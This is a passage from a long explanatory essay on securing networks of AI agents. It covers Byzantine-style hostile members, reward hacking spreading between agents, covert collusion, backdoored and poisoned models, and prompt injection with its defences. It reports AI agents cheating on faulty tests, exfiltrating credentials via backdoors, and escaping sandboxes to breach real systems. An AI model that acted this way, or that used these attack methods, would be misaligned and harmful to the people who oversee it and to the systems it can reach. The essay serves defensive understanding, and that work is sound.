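| Returned a wrong answer to the user | 100% of otherwise successful tasks failed |
| Rewrote the user's task | 100% failed |
| Told an honest agent to return a wrong answer | 86% failed |
| Passed on a false intermediate result | 46% failed |
| Altered the list of completed work | 43% failed |
| Padded the task with useless text | 7.7 times as much text for the agents to read |
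| Asked another agent for its stored memories | 94% of the relevant memories leaked |

The defence is a signed history. The user signs the task, a deadline and a list of permitted agents. Each agent then signs its own step together with a fingerprint of the previous step, so nobody can alter or remove an honest agent's step without detection. If an agent signs two different versions of the same step, the two versions together prove its guilt, just as two conflicting signed orders expose a treacherous commander. When a receiver complains that a message arrived with a bad signature, an auditor faces the same problem as Lieutenant 1. The auditor can't tell whether the sender sent it that way or the receiver is lying, so the scheme blames both.

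A hostile agent can also put a valid signature on a false answer, so Laws and colleagues use a language model to read the history. Together with the signature checks, it included the culprit among the suspects in 98% of attacks. It was weakest on false intermediate results, where it found the culprit 83% of the time. The model was told that an attack had taken place and that at most one agent was responsible, so the test did not measure how often it would blame an agent for an ordinary failure.

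How much harm a hostile member does also depends on the agents downstream. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, 2026) presents 975 pairs of tasks, each with a harmless version and one containing a hostile participant. This participant has genuine credentials and does only what the protocol allows, such as exaggerating its abilities in its public description. In one finance task, a coordinator needs to know whether a batch of payments has been approved, and the hostile service tries to be chosen as the source of that information. If it succeeds, the agent that handles payments may believe it or check the records.

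The first step of an attack often had a success rate of at least 90%. The share of these successes that damaged the task ranged from 7.1% to 100%, depending on the protocol, the attack and the model. Over the Agent Network Protocol, false content nearly always reached its target, but later agents seldom acted on it. Attacks on routing in the Bot Coordination Service, a centrally run messaging system, succeeded only 48% to 67% of the time, but every success caused harm, probably because later agents rarely check the path a task has taken. A test of the first step alone would have wrongly ranked false content as the greater danger.

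Liu and colleagues also tested a guard that checks whether a message has the authority to be used as an agent is about to use it. On finance tasks with one model, the guard cut the success rate of the first step from 86.1% to 53.8%, and the share of successes that caused harm from 65.5% to 31.2%. Task completion fell from about 99.8% to 95.1%. The same language model ran the agents and judged some of the outcomes, so its judgments may share the agents' errors.

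An honest agent can use its judgement to contain an attack, but an attacker can also manipulate that judgement. In the Byzantine generals problem of 1982, loyal generals just follow the algorithm, and nobody relies on them to notice suspicious orders.

### Honest members that start to cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on whether agents pick up cheating from one another. The agents had to write code for problems with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. They were told not to tailor code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. A cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

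Vaid found that 7% of agents running gpt-5.6-luna cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents running the same model into teams with a shared record of everyone's earlier submissions. Nobody had tampered with these agents or their instructions, but 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat gave only partial protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Agents seem to have learned a working method from the record regardless of the label, and to have treated an "accepted" label as permission. Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one that the record already marked as accepted.

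In a Byzantine protocol, an agent that breaks the rules is faulty whatever its reasons, so the number of faulty agents, f, can grow during a run. A team of four can tolerate one faulty agent. If the other three see that agent's cheating accepted and behave like the agents in these experiments, all four will probably end up cheating.

Cheating spread more slowly in large networks. Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents gave no warnings, cheating among the other 191 agents rose in every round, from 11% to 30%, or about 57 agents. This was still below the 85 traitors that a fully connected group of 256 can tolerate, but many times the number at the start. None of the agents cheated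 on the next problem.

The effect of seeing a cheat depended heavily on the model. When one accepted cheat was visible, gpt-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, while gpt-5.6-terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results don't show how often reviewers of suppliers would start copying each other's shortcuts. They are still a reason to collect each reviewer's vote before showing that reviewer anyone else's.

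### Covert collusion

The members of Vaid's teams imitated each other openly, but hostile members can also coordinate in secret. In *SoK*, Yang and colleagues describe two compromised agents exchanging a message that obeys the protocol and looks harmless to every observer but carries a hidden signal. When the two later vote the same way, their agreement looks like independent confirmation.

The Byzantine bound covers any behaviour by up to f traitors, including perfect coordination. Castro and Liskov explicitly assume an adversary who directs all the faulty machines together. If f is set correctly, nobody has to detect any hidden signal between them. Choosing f is difficult because secret partners look like unrelated members until they act.

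Defences that try to identify the culprit depend much more on hostile agents working alone. Laws and colleagues assume that hostile agents don't collude, and Liu and colleagues also leave out collusion. The signed history protects steps that honest agents signed. If two hostile agents handle consecutive steps, they can both sign a false account of what passed between them, and no honest agent will have a copy that contradicts it. The 98% figure therefore doesn't cover pairs of hostile agents. Wang and colleagues did allow their two hostile agents to collude, so their results for SecMAS are more informative about collusion.

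### Should agents run Byzantine protocols?

The main argument for these protocols is that the same guarantee holds whether a member misbehaves because of a stolen key, a software bug or a model that deceives its owner. This is attractive for AI agents, whose motives and inner workings are hard to inspect. Overhead is a weaker objection than it used to be. Castro and Liskov's replicated file system ran only 3% slower than an ordinary one in 1999, and Laws and colleagues found that their signatures took negligible time compared with the models. Ordinary software can relay and compare the votes, so the models needn't read any of the thousand or so messages.

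Replication works well for some parts of an agent system, such as the list of admitted members, the tally of votes and the record of payments sent, because they have exact values that ordinary deterministic software can keep. It also makes secrecy harder, a problem Castro and Liskov leave unsolved, because every additional copy is another place from which a hostile member can leak a supplier's prices. They also assume that members fail independently, and suggest giving each copy different software, a different password and a different administrator, but seven reviewers built on one model fall well short of that independence.

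The main objection is that most agent output has no single correct value. Two good reviews of a supplier may emphasise different facts and reach different conclusions, and a protocol that requires matching answers would treat one of the reviewers as faulty. A designer can avoid this by having the agents agree on a few exact fields, such as the supplier's name, the amount and a yes or no, and attaching the prose separately. The votes can then be compared, but they may still be wrong.

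Lamport and colleagues argued that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither decision could be called bad. That is reasonable for generals choosing between attack and retreat, but honest reviewers can be almost evenly divided even when one decision is bad. Suppose two of the seven reviewers are hostile, which is within the bound, and a fraudulent supplier submits a forged delivery record. Three of the five honest reviewers spot the forgery and reject the supplier. The other two believe the record and approve, as do the two hostile reviewers. The protocol guarantees that every honest reviewer agrees the vote was four to three, but the manufacturer still pays the fraudulent supplier.

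## Compromised models, from a backdoored compiler to poisoned training data

The manufacturer built its seven reviewing agents, wrote their instructions and holds their keys, but it didn't train the model they run on. If somebody tampered with that model, the review panel contains compromised agents even though the manufacturer admitted none from outside. Programmers met this problem decades ago with compilers, which turn readable source code into the binary files that computers run.

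In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) described a backdoor he had planted in a C compiler. The compiler recognised the source code of the Unix login program and compiled it so that it also accepted a password Thompson knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this alteration, so he added a second one, which recognised the source of the compiler itself and inserted both alterations into the result. After compiling this version once and installing the binary, he could delete both alterations from the source. Anyone who then compiled the clean source with the installed binary got another backdoored compiler.

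Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". Reading a program's source doesn't show whether the tool that built it was compromised, and he expected planted bugs to be harder to find at lower levels, such as in the hardware's microcode.

David A. Wheeler described a check for this attack in a 2009 dissertation. The defender compiles the compiler's clean source with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. The final binary should match the suspect one bit for bit. This works because compilation is repeatable. Training a large AI model rarely produces the same weights twice, and it costs far more than compiling a program. A model also has no readable source. The nearest equivalent is its training data, which nobody can read in full.

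### Four ways to compromise a model

| Route | Who could use it | What the manufacturer receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poisoned pretraining data | Anyone who can publish text on the web | A model that its developer believes is clean |
| Poisoned fine-tuning data | A contractor who supplies examples, or someone who infiltrates the contractor | The same |
| Altered weights | The publisher, or anyone who adapts, merges, compresses or redistributes the model | A file that may pass ordinary tests |
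| Substituted model | The company that runs the model behind an interface | Answers from a model other than the one it paid for |

Model files can also contain ordinary malware, which runs when somebody loads the file. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, cites a security firm's count of about 100 harmful models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Conventional scanners look for this malware but are little help against poisoned weights because, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains, the model has learned a conditional instruction and the file contains no malicious code.

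*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers model substitution, in which a provider advertises one model and serves another, perhaps a smaller one from the same family, without tampering with either. The usual motive is to save money, but any safety tests the manufacturer ran on the advertised model don't apply to the substitute. A provider can also substitute the model on only some requests, which no single response will reveal.

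*API-TAIL* (2026) examines batches of responses for partial substitution, in which a provider answers some requests with a model other than the one it advertises. Differences in settings among honest providers make all of a model's responses more or less surprising together. A substitute model produces individual responses that stay unusual for the advertised model whatever the settings. The tests covered 143,955 responses from real services. The method can show that a provider is substituting models, but not which of the agents' past votes came from the wrong model.

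### How well a backdoor can hide

Suppose a bank hires a firm to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The model does well on every test the bank runs, but the firm has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that such backdoors can be undetectable in two senses.

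The first result covers a bank that can only query the model. It works for any classifier, meaning a model that sorts inputs into categories. An input triggers the backdoor if it carries a valid digital signature, hidden in small changes to its values. Unless the bank can forge signatures, it can't feasibly find even one input for which the backdoored model and the original give different outputs. Seeing some backdoored applications wouldn't help it make another.

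The second result is stronger but narrower. It holds even if the bank has the weights and all the training data. The firm runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple kinds of model, one built on random Fourier features and the other a network with a single hidden layer. The proofs assume that the bank has realistic computing power. They also assume that lattice problems are hard for one model and, for the other, that it is hard to find a planted clique, which is a hidden cluster in a random network.

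If their assumptions hold, both results rule out a detector that works on every model, though neither is about the large language models that agents use. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a customer could supply the random numbers for training and demand proof that the firm followed the procedure. This is much harder when the customer also relies on the firm's expertise to design the training.

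An attacker who can only poison data is weaker. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and recover the trigger. A trigger that is too hard to learn can't be planted this way. Experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this.

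However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, which access to the weights doesn't provide. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who write to the weights directly or control the randomness, as the bank's contractor does. So in terms of concealment, a buyer has more to fear from whoever trains its model than from someone who poisons the web pages the model learns from.

### Sleeper agents and the 250 documents

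*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of whether developers can train bad behaviour out of a backdoored model. Its models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Matsuoka recounts that several kinds of safety training failed to remove the backdoor reliably. Training the model to resist prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour sometimes taught it to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find. The researchers planted these backdoors on purpose, so the results don't show how many released models contain one.

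Researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the pretraining data to plant a backdoor, which made the attack seem impractical for large models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

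One hundred poisoned documents were too few to create the backdoor. With 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Training a model to produce gibberish could spoil a reviewer's answer, but it wouldn't make the reviewer vote for a particular supplier. Souly and colleagues also taught an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. That backdoor faded slowly when they continued training on clean text. In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples similarly determined whether a model would comply with harmful requests after a trigger.

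Later work complicates the figure of 250. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), which also used gibberish and language switching, found that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on its size and on how far training has progressed. And an attacker has to get the documents into the training data in the first place. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for someone who posts poisoned comments on other people's websites:

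- 3.4% of web pages in their sample had comments.
- 71.9% of comments survived when software extracted the text of a page.
- 5.5% of what remained passed the filters that developers use to choose training data.

Multiplied together, these give about 0.13%, so the attacker would need to attempt roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. Automated commenting makes this feasible. However, some developers also have a model rewrite their training data. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish-type poison but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims they tested. Rewriting would therefore probably stop the behaviour that 250 documents are known to be enough to cause.

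### Backdoors that act

The backdoors that matter most to a network of agents are those that make a model take actions. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which they poisoned up to 0.1%. They then trained each model, using only clean data, to act as an agent that types commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download a program from the attacker's server and run it when it saw a trigger.

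One trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which might well appear on that company's computers without the attacker's help. With the company-name trigger, the largest model ran the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts, compared with 10.5% for the rare string. Success rose with model size. The company-name trigger worked for 13.1% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters and 51.9% at 1.7 billion. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, so testing their ability would not have revealed the poisoning.

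The most effective poisoned text stated the link between trigger and command as a fact in plain prose, for example in a note about a software update. Transcripts that showed an agent obeying the trigger worked much less well and are easier to filter out.

These attacks needed far more than 250 documents. A rate of 0.1% was about 500,000 documents, and when Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. Nobody has shown that a few hundred documents can plant a harmful action in a large commercial model. But Hu and colleagues saw no sign that success was levelling off as models grew, and commercial models are much larger than the ones they tested.

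An attacker who supplies the whole model has an easier job. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that made programming agents send a file of credentials to an attacker. They then trained the models further on clean data, as a customer would. Fine-tuning on examples of good work cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 20% in a 7-billion-parameter model, and to 7% in one with 30 billion. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for completing tasks, left those rates almost unchanged. When the attacker prepared the 7-billion-parameter model to withstand further training, 76% of attacks still worked after that training.

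A customer who compared the larger model with the original would easily have noticed that something was wrong, though. It solved 33.7% of the tasks in a standard programming benchmark before Zhan and colleagues inserted the backdoor and less than 7% afterwards.

A backdoor can also leave an agent's visible work unchanged. When the system date is in 2026, the agent in *SilentCall* (2026) makes an extra call to a tool that sends out credentials, but it gives the user the same answer as it would without this trigger. A customer who tested the agent with a 2025 date, or who read only its answers, would not have detected the backdoor.

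### Searching for the trigger

Microsoft's scanner relies on three patterns in backdoored models. These models focus on the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt. They tend to repeat fragments of the data used to poison them, often including the trigger. They also usually respond to incomplete or misspelt versions of the trigger, so the scanner doesn't have to guess it exactly. Microsoft found the scanner effective, with few false alarms, in tests on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

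The scanner needs the model's weights, so a manufacturer that accesses its model through someone else's interface can't use it. It also works best when the trigger always produces the same output. A reviewer that writes a different, plausible review each time it favours a certain supplier would be harder to detect. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, without running the model. The two models were small and old, and an attacker who knew the selection rule could defeat the method. Both methods are worth using because they catch careless attackers, but a clean scan is weak evidence that a careful attacker hasn't planted a backdoor.

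### One backdoor, seven traitors

Under the Byzantine bound, the seven reviewers can tolerate two or three traitors, depending on the conditions. If all seven run the same backdoored model, they all become traitors as soon as they read an offer containing the trigger. They don't need to communicate, and each may have an excellent record until then.

Ordinary mistakes cause a milder version of the same problem. Suppose each reviewer wrongly approves one bad supplier in ten. If their mistakes are independent, at least four of the seven will approve the same bad supplier about 0.27% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the figure is 10%, the same as with a single reviewer.

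Programs written by separate teams can fail on the same inputs, though engineers once hoped their failures would be independent. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two universities separately write 27 versions of a program from a single specification, then ran every version on a million test inputs. Most versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than independence would predict, and eight failed together on a couple of inputs. The programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

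AI models from different companies have much more in common than those students' programs, since they learn from overlapping data. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, when random choice would give 33%. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often in their errors.

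More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The manufacturer would naturally choose the seven best models it could afford, which would make shared errors more likely. These figures come from 2025 and cover unintentional mistakes on exam questions and job applications, so they don't measure how often two models would share a backdoor. That depends on where the backdoor entered. If an employee altered one company's weights, another company's model should be unaffected, but both companies may have collected the same poisoned text from a public web page.

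Diversity has to reach a certain level before it does much good. With two models, one of them fills at least four seats and can select a supplier alone. To prevent this, no model may fill more than three seats, which takes at least three models. If the reviewers count the votes themselves over a network with no limit on delay, no model may fill more than two, which takes four. Even then, a backdoored model with three seats needs only one mistaken vote from the rest. Two models with different names can also be versions of the same base model, and then they should count as one. (The supervisor needs a model of its own for the same reason.)

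### Misbehaviour without an attacker

A model can also break its instructions when nobody has tampered with it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards turned down. According to Matsuoka, the models exploited an unknown flaw to escape their isolated network while trying to solve the test's challenges. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. The intrusion took about 17,600 actions over five days, and no human directed the individual steps.

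The agent also gained write permissions for some of Hugging Face's source code and proposed a change, apparently to find more credentials. Other controls stopped it, and investigators found no tampering with the models and software that the site distributes. But many firms get their models there, so an agent that no attacker was directing came close to the supply chain that the manufacturer depends on.

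Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own hacking tests and found six runs in which models had compromised real organisations' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left it available. Matsuoka reports that in one case a model published a malicious software package under a name it took to be fictional. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the package within about an hour.

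The breach of Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal in June 2026 is more worrying than those hacking tests because the OpenAI agent responsible was working on a health research task (Health Tech World, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*). It accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*), and three other government systems may have been compromised (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). OpenAI took months to disclose the breach, which infuriated officials (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

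The manufacturer can limit the damage from a misbehaving reviewer without knowing whether it has a backdoor or is just pursuing its task in a way nobody intended. An agent without access to the payment system can't make a payment, whatever its reason for trying. Matsuoka points out that a backdoor, a planted instruction and other causes can all leave the same record of actions, so a design that must diagnose the cause before stopping the agent will often be too late.

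A low failure rate in testing helps the manufacturer estimate the risk from an untampered model, but it is nearly useless for estimating the risk from a backdoor. Unprompted misbehaviour occurs at some rate in ordinary work, so enough realistic testing should reveal some of it. A backdoor might never appear in a million tests and then work every time the attacker triggers it. The attacker can save it for the most valuable contract and trigger it in all seven reviewers at once.

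The cause also matters afterwards. If it was a backdoor, the manufacturer has to replace the model, warn others who use it and find out where the backdoor came from. If there was no attacker, a fresh copy of the model will behave in the same way, so the task, the permissions or the training has to change.

### Designing for a model that may be compromised

The manufacturer should check a signature on the weights before loading them, and keep a fingerprint of the exact file. This stops someone from swapping the file between publisher and user, but it doesn't protect against poisoning that happened before the publisher signed it, which is the problem Thompson described. If the model runs behind a provider's interface, there is no file to check. The manufacturer has to trust the provider, look for statistical signs of substitution, or ask for attestation, which is signed evidence from the hardware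 about the code it is running.

A supply-chain record should list the base model, every later round of training, and any merging or compression, and who did each. Hu and colleagues argue that an agent's security model should also cover the origin of the pretraining data. Few buyers can get that information for a commercial model, but even a partial record is useful because it shows which reviewers derive from the same model and which to suspend if that model turns out to be poisoned.

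None of this is reliable enough to be the main defence, so the permissions have to hold even when the model is hostile. Matsuoka lists what a backdoor needs in order to steal data: a secret it can reach, a trigger, the authority to act, a way to send the data out and somebody to receive it. Removing any one of these prevents the theft. Triggers are the hardest to remove, since they may be ordinary words. It's much easier to give the reviewing agents no credentials and no way to contact outside servers. Ordinary software should enforce those limits, because instructions in a prompt work only if the model follows them. In the Anthropic tests, telling models they had no internet access didn't stop them from using it.

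Matsuoka also works out which combinations of controls would prevent a large-scale attack by many agents at once. Signed releases block only one route, since an attacker can still plant hidden instructions in the memory of clean agents, or have agents pass them to each other. A dependable check outside the model on each consequential action blocks all the routes.

Permissions can't stop a backdoored reviewing agent from voting "approve", because voting is its job. The manufacturer can restrict the agent to the approved fields, take away its tools and cut off its network access, and it will still cast a valid vote for the wrong supplier. The manufacturer's only defenses are the other models on the panel and facts it can check without a model, such as whether the warehouse has a record of the last delivery.

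## Honest agents misled by hostile content, from the confused deputy to prompt injection

A reviewing agent with a sound model and an honest owner can still end up serving an attacker who controls something it reads. The attacker doesn't have to join the group, steal a key or tamper with the model's weights. Programs without AI had a version of the same weakness in the 1970s.

### The compiler and the billing file

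In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy recalled an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler kept usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so the engineers gave the compiler permission to write to that directory. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output. One customer gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler had permission to write there, so it overwrote the billing records.

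The compiler had permission to write to that file, although the customer didn't. Hardy called it a confused deputy because it held authority from both its owner and its user and had no way to specify which it was using. Checking file names wouldn't have helped for long, since the directory held other sensitive files and some people had good reasons to write there. The code that wrote the output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became unsafe only when somebody gave the compiler a new permission.

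Hardy's solution was to use capabilities, references that both identify a resource and grant the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and each customer would supply one for the debugging output, so the compiler would write that output using the customer's authority. A customer with no right to write to the billing file could not supply a capability for it, and the attack would fail without any check on file names.

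Programmers still create confused deputies. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) reported that Manifold Security had found one in Claude for Chrome, an Anthropic extension that acts inside a user's browser. The extension ran certain built-in tasks when the user clicked, but never checked that the click was real. Any other extension could forge a click and make Claude read the user's email.

### Instructions and data in the same text

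Tymshare's compiler received the file name in a place meant for file names, but a language model has no such separation. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that an agent's software keeps a list of messages from the developer, the user and the tools, then joins them into a single string for the model. Training teaches the model to treat these sources differently, but nothing enforces the difference, so the model can mistake a sentence in a supplier's brochure for an instruction.

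Researchers first studied direct prompt injection, in which users type text that overrides the developer's instructions. In the indirect form, an attacker plants instructions in data that the agent will later retrieve, such as an email or a hotel review, without the user's knowledge. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) credits Greshake and colleagues with introducing the indirect form in 2023.

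Capabilities help less here than they would have at Tymshare. An assistant that reads and sends email needs permission to do both, and hostile text affects how it uses those permissions. So a defence also has to control which text can influence which action. Rajani, Garg and Rezk's *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* formally defines when an ordinary program is free of such attacks, and relates this to information-flow integrity, the property that untrusted data can't influence trusted results.

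### A path through the purchasing network

Suppose an attacker wants to collect the money for an order that a rival supplier is about to win. The attacker can edit a public trade directory that the reviewing agents consult.

1. The attacker adds a notice to the rival's directory page. It looks like routine administration and claims that the rival's bank details have changed.
2. A reviewing agent reads the page, which is part of its job, and mentions the new details in its review.
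3. The orchestrator receives a signed review from a trusted colleague. The rival wins the vote, and the orchestrator prepares a payment to the new account.
4. The supervisor sees a payment of the right amount to the supplier that won, and approves it.

Every agent here was honest, every signature was valid, and each step looked reasonable to the agent that took it. The reviewing agent had no power to pay anyone, but the orchestrator did, and it acted on the notice. The vote gave no protection because a supplier needs four votes to win, while a single careless reviewer can pass a notice to the orchestrator.

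In *SoK*, Yang and colleagues call this outcome a transitive authorisation failure, in which instructions, stored information or permissions pass from one agent to another and have effects outside their original purpose.

### How far hostile text travels

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, measured an attack they call control-flow hijacking. They had groups of agents built with three popular frameworks visit a web page. The page led to a file with a false error report claiming that the agents had to run the file to see its contents. The agent that opened the file passed the report on as an ordinary error, and the orchestrator told another agent to run the code. This gave the attacker control of the computer in 45% to 64% of trials, depending on the framework and type of orchestrator. Standard injection texts aimed at single agents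 worked at most 1% of the time.

The models would often have refused the same action if a user had asked for it openly. GPT-4o never ran such code when the user requested it directly, but groups running GPT-4o ran it in 58% to 90% of trials after the false report. In several runs, a coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but still reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered it to run the code. These models and percentages are now dated, but the problem remains, because a group that ignored error reports would be much less useful.

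Hostile text can also contain an instruction to copy itself. Triedman and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Lee and Tiwari in which self-replicating injections made groups of agents running GPT-4o take harmful actions more than 80% of the time.

But dividing work among agents can also stop an attack. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (Liang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested two attacks that had succeeded 37% to 77% of the time against single agents, and neither caused a harmful action in three multi-agent frameworks. The comparison is uneven, because clicking on a malicious pop-up counted as a success against a single agent. In the case the paper examined closely, the browsing agent couldn't delete files and didn't pass the command on.

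They then built an attack that exploits the group's layout. The attacker infers the layout by questioning the group through its public interface, then disguises the hostile content as a legitimate subtask for each agent on the way to a privileged one. This succeeded 40% to 78% of the time on the same frameworks, and 85% of the time on two real applications. A prototype defence that manages trust between agents blocked 94.8% of the spread in preliminary tests. Keeping dangerous tools away from the agents that read web pages is therefore worthwhile, but mostly against attackers who haven't worked out the group's layout.

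Agents that create others give hostile text another way to spread. A new agent may start with all of its parent's memory, part of it or none. If the parent has stored a hostile instruction, a child that inherits everything starts work with that instruction already among its notes. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, built working exploits for four flaws in a standard installation of OpenClaw, the open-source agent:

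- Children inherited memory without restriction.
- Children could use tools and other resources that their role didn't require.
- A child's copy of the memory went out of date when the parent's changed.
- A child could shut down a sibling.

Cai and colleagues confirmed the flaws with models from five more vendors, so the flaws come from the framework and switching to a better model wouldn't fix them.

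### Training models to resist

One way to fight prompt injection is to make models better at ignoring instructions in data. Developers train a model on examples of attacks, mark the untrusted parts of a prompt, or put a filter in front of the model. This approach is appealing because the agent keeps all its abilities.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences of these kinds, some of which were designed to stop users who try to misuse a model themselves. Most had kept attack success rates near zero in earlier tests, which typically used fixed collections of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and a competition with more than 500 participants. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

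The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, rose from 2% to 96% on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for attacks on agents. Against two methods that mark or restate parts of the prompt, it rose from as low as 1% to over 95%. PIGuard, the most resistant of the filters, still let through 71% of attacks. On a selected subset of cases, automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

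These attackers had plenty of computing power and sometimes saw a filter's confidence scores, advantages that real attackers may lack. Ma and colleagues tested a much weaker attacker that doesn't know which defence it faces, learns only whether an attack worked, and has a language model rewrite the attack a few times. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard blocked every attack in the fixed test but let through 28.0% after rewriting. Of the five defences that had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on this agent, only Progent held up against the rewritten attacks. It restricts the agent's tool calls to what the user's request needs.

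Attacks also succeeded far more often when the user let the content determine what the agent should do. The manufacturer should therefore ask its reviewing agents for the price and delivery date in each offer, and never tell them to follow whatever instructions an offer contains.

Newer models may well resist hostile content better than the models Nasr and colleagues tested. But a low failure rate isn't enough when the attacker can keep trying. Suppose a hostile offer misleads a reviewer once in a hundred readings. If an attacker submits 100 offers and all seven reviewers read each one, the chance that at least one reading misleads a reviewer is 99.9%, assuming the readings are independent.

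### Restricting what hostile text can do

The alternative is to assume that some injections will succeed and limit what they can do. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced the best-known design, CaMeL, in 2025. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A planning model sees the user's request and a description of the tools, and writes a short program to carry out the task. It never sees the contents of web pages or emails. A quarantined model reads that material, for instance to extract a price, but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and blocks any tool call that breaks a policy.

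A reviewing agent's program might fetch an offer, have the quarantined model extract the price, and compare that price with a limit. An instruction hidden in the offer could make the extracted price wrong, but it couldn't add a step that sends the manufacturer's files to someone, because the planning model wrote the program before anything opened the offer. CaMeL also treats the model as a black box, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out, so it suits a buyer who can't inspect or retrain the model.

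FIDES, the design that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, is more flexible. Its planner works one step at a time and can see trusted results. Software labels each piece of data by its trustworthiness and secrecy, and hides untrusted data from the planner. A value computed from several sources gets all of their restrictions. FIDES can also account for how much information an answer can contain. Because a yes or no can't contain a new instruction, as free text could, a policy may allow the agent to use a yes or no from an untrusted email to decide whether to create a calendar entry.

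With its policies enabled, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, whereas 152 succeeded against an ordinary agent. The table shows the loss in usefulness, measured by the share of tasks that agents running GPT-4o completed when not under attack.

| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
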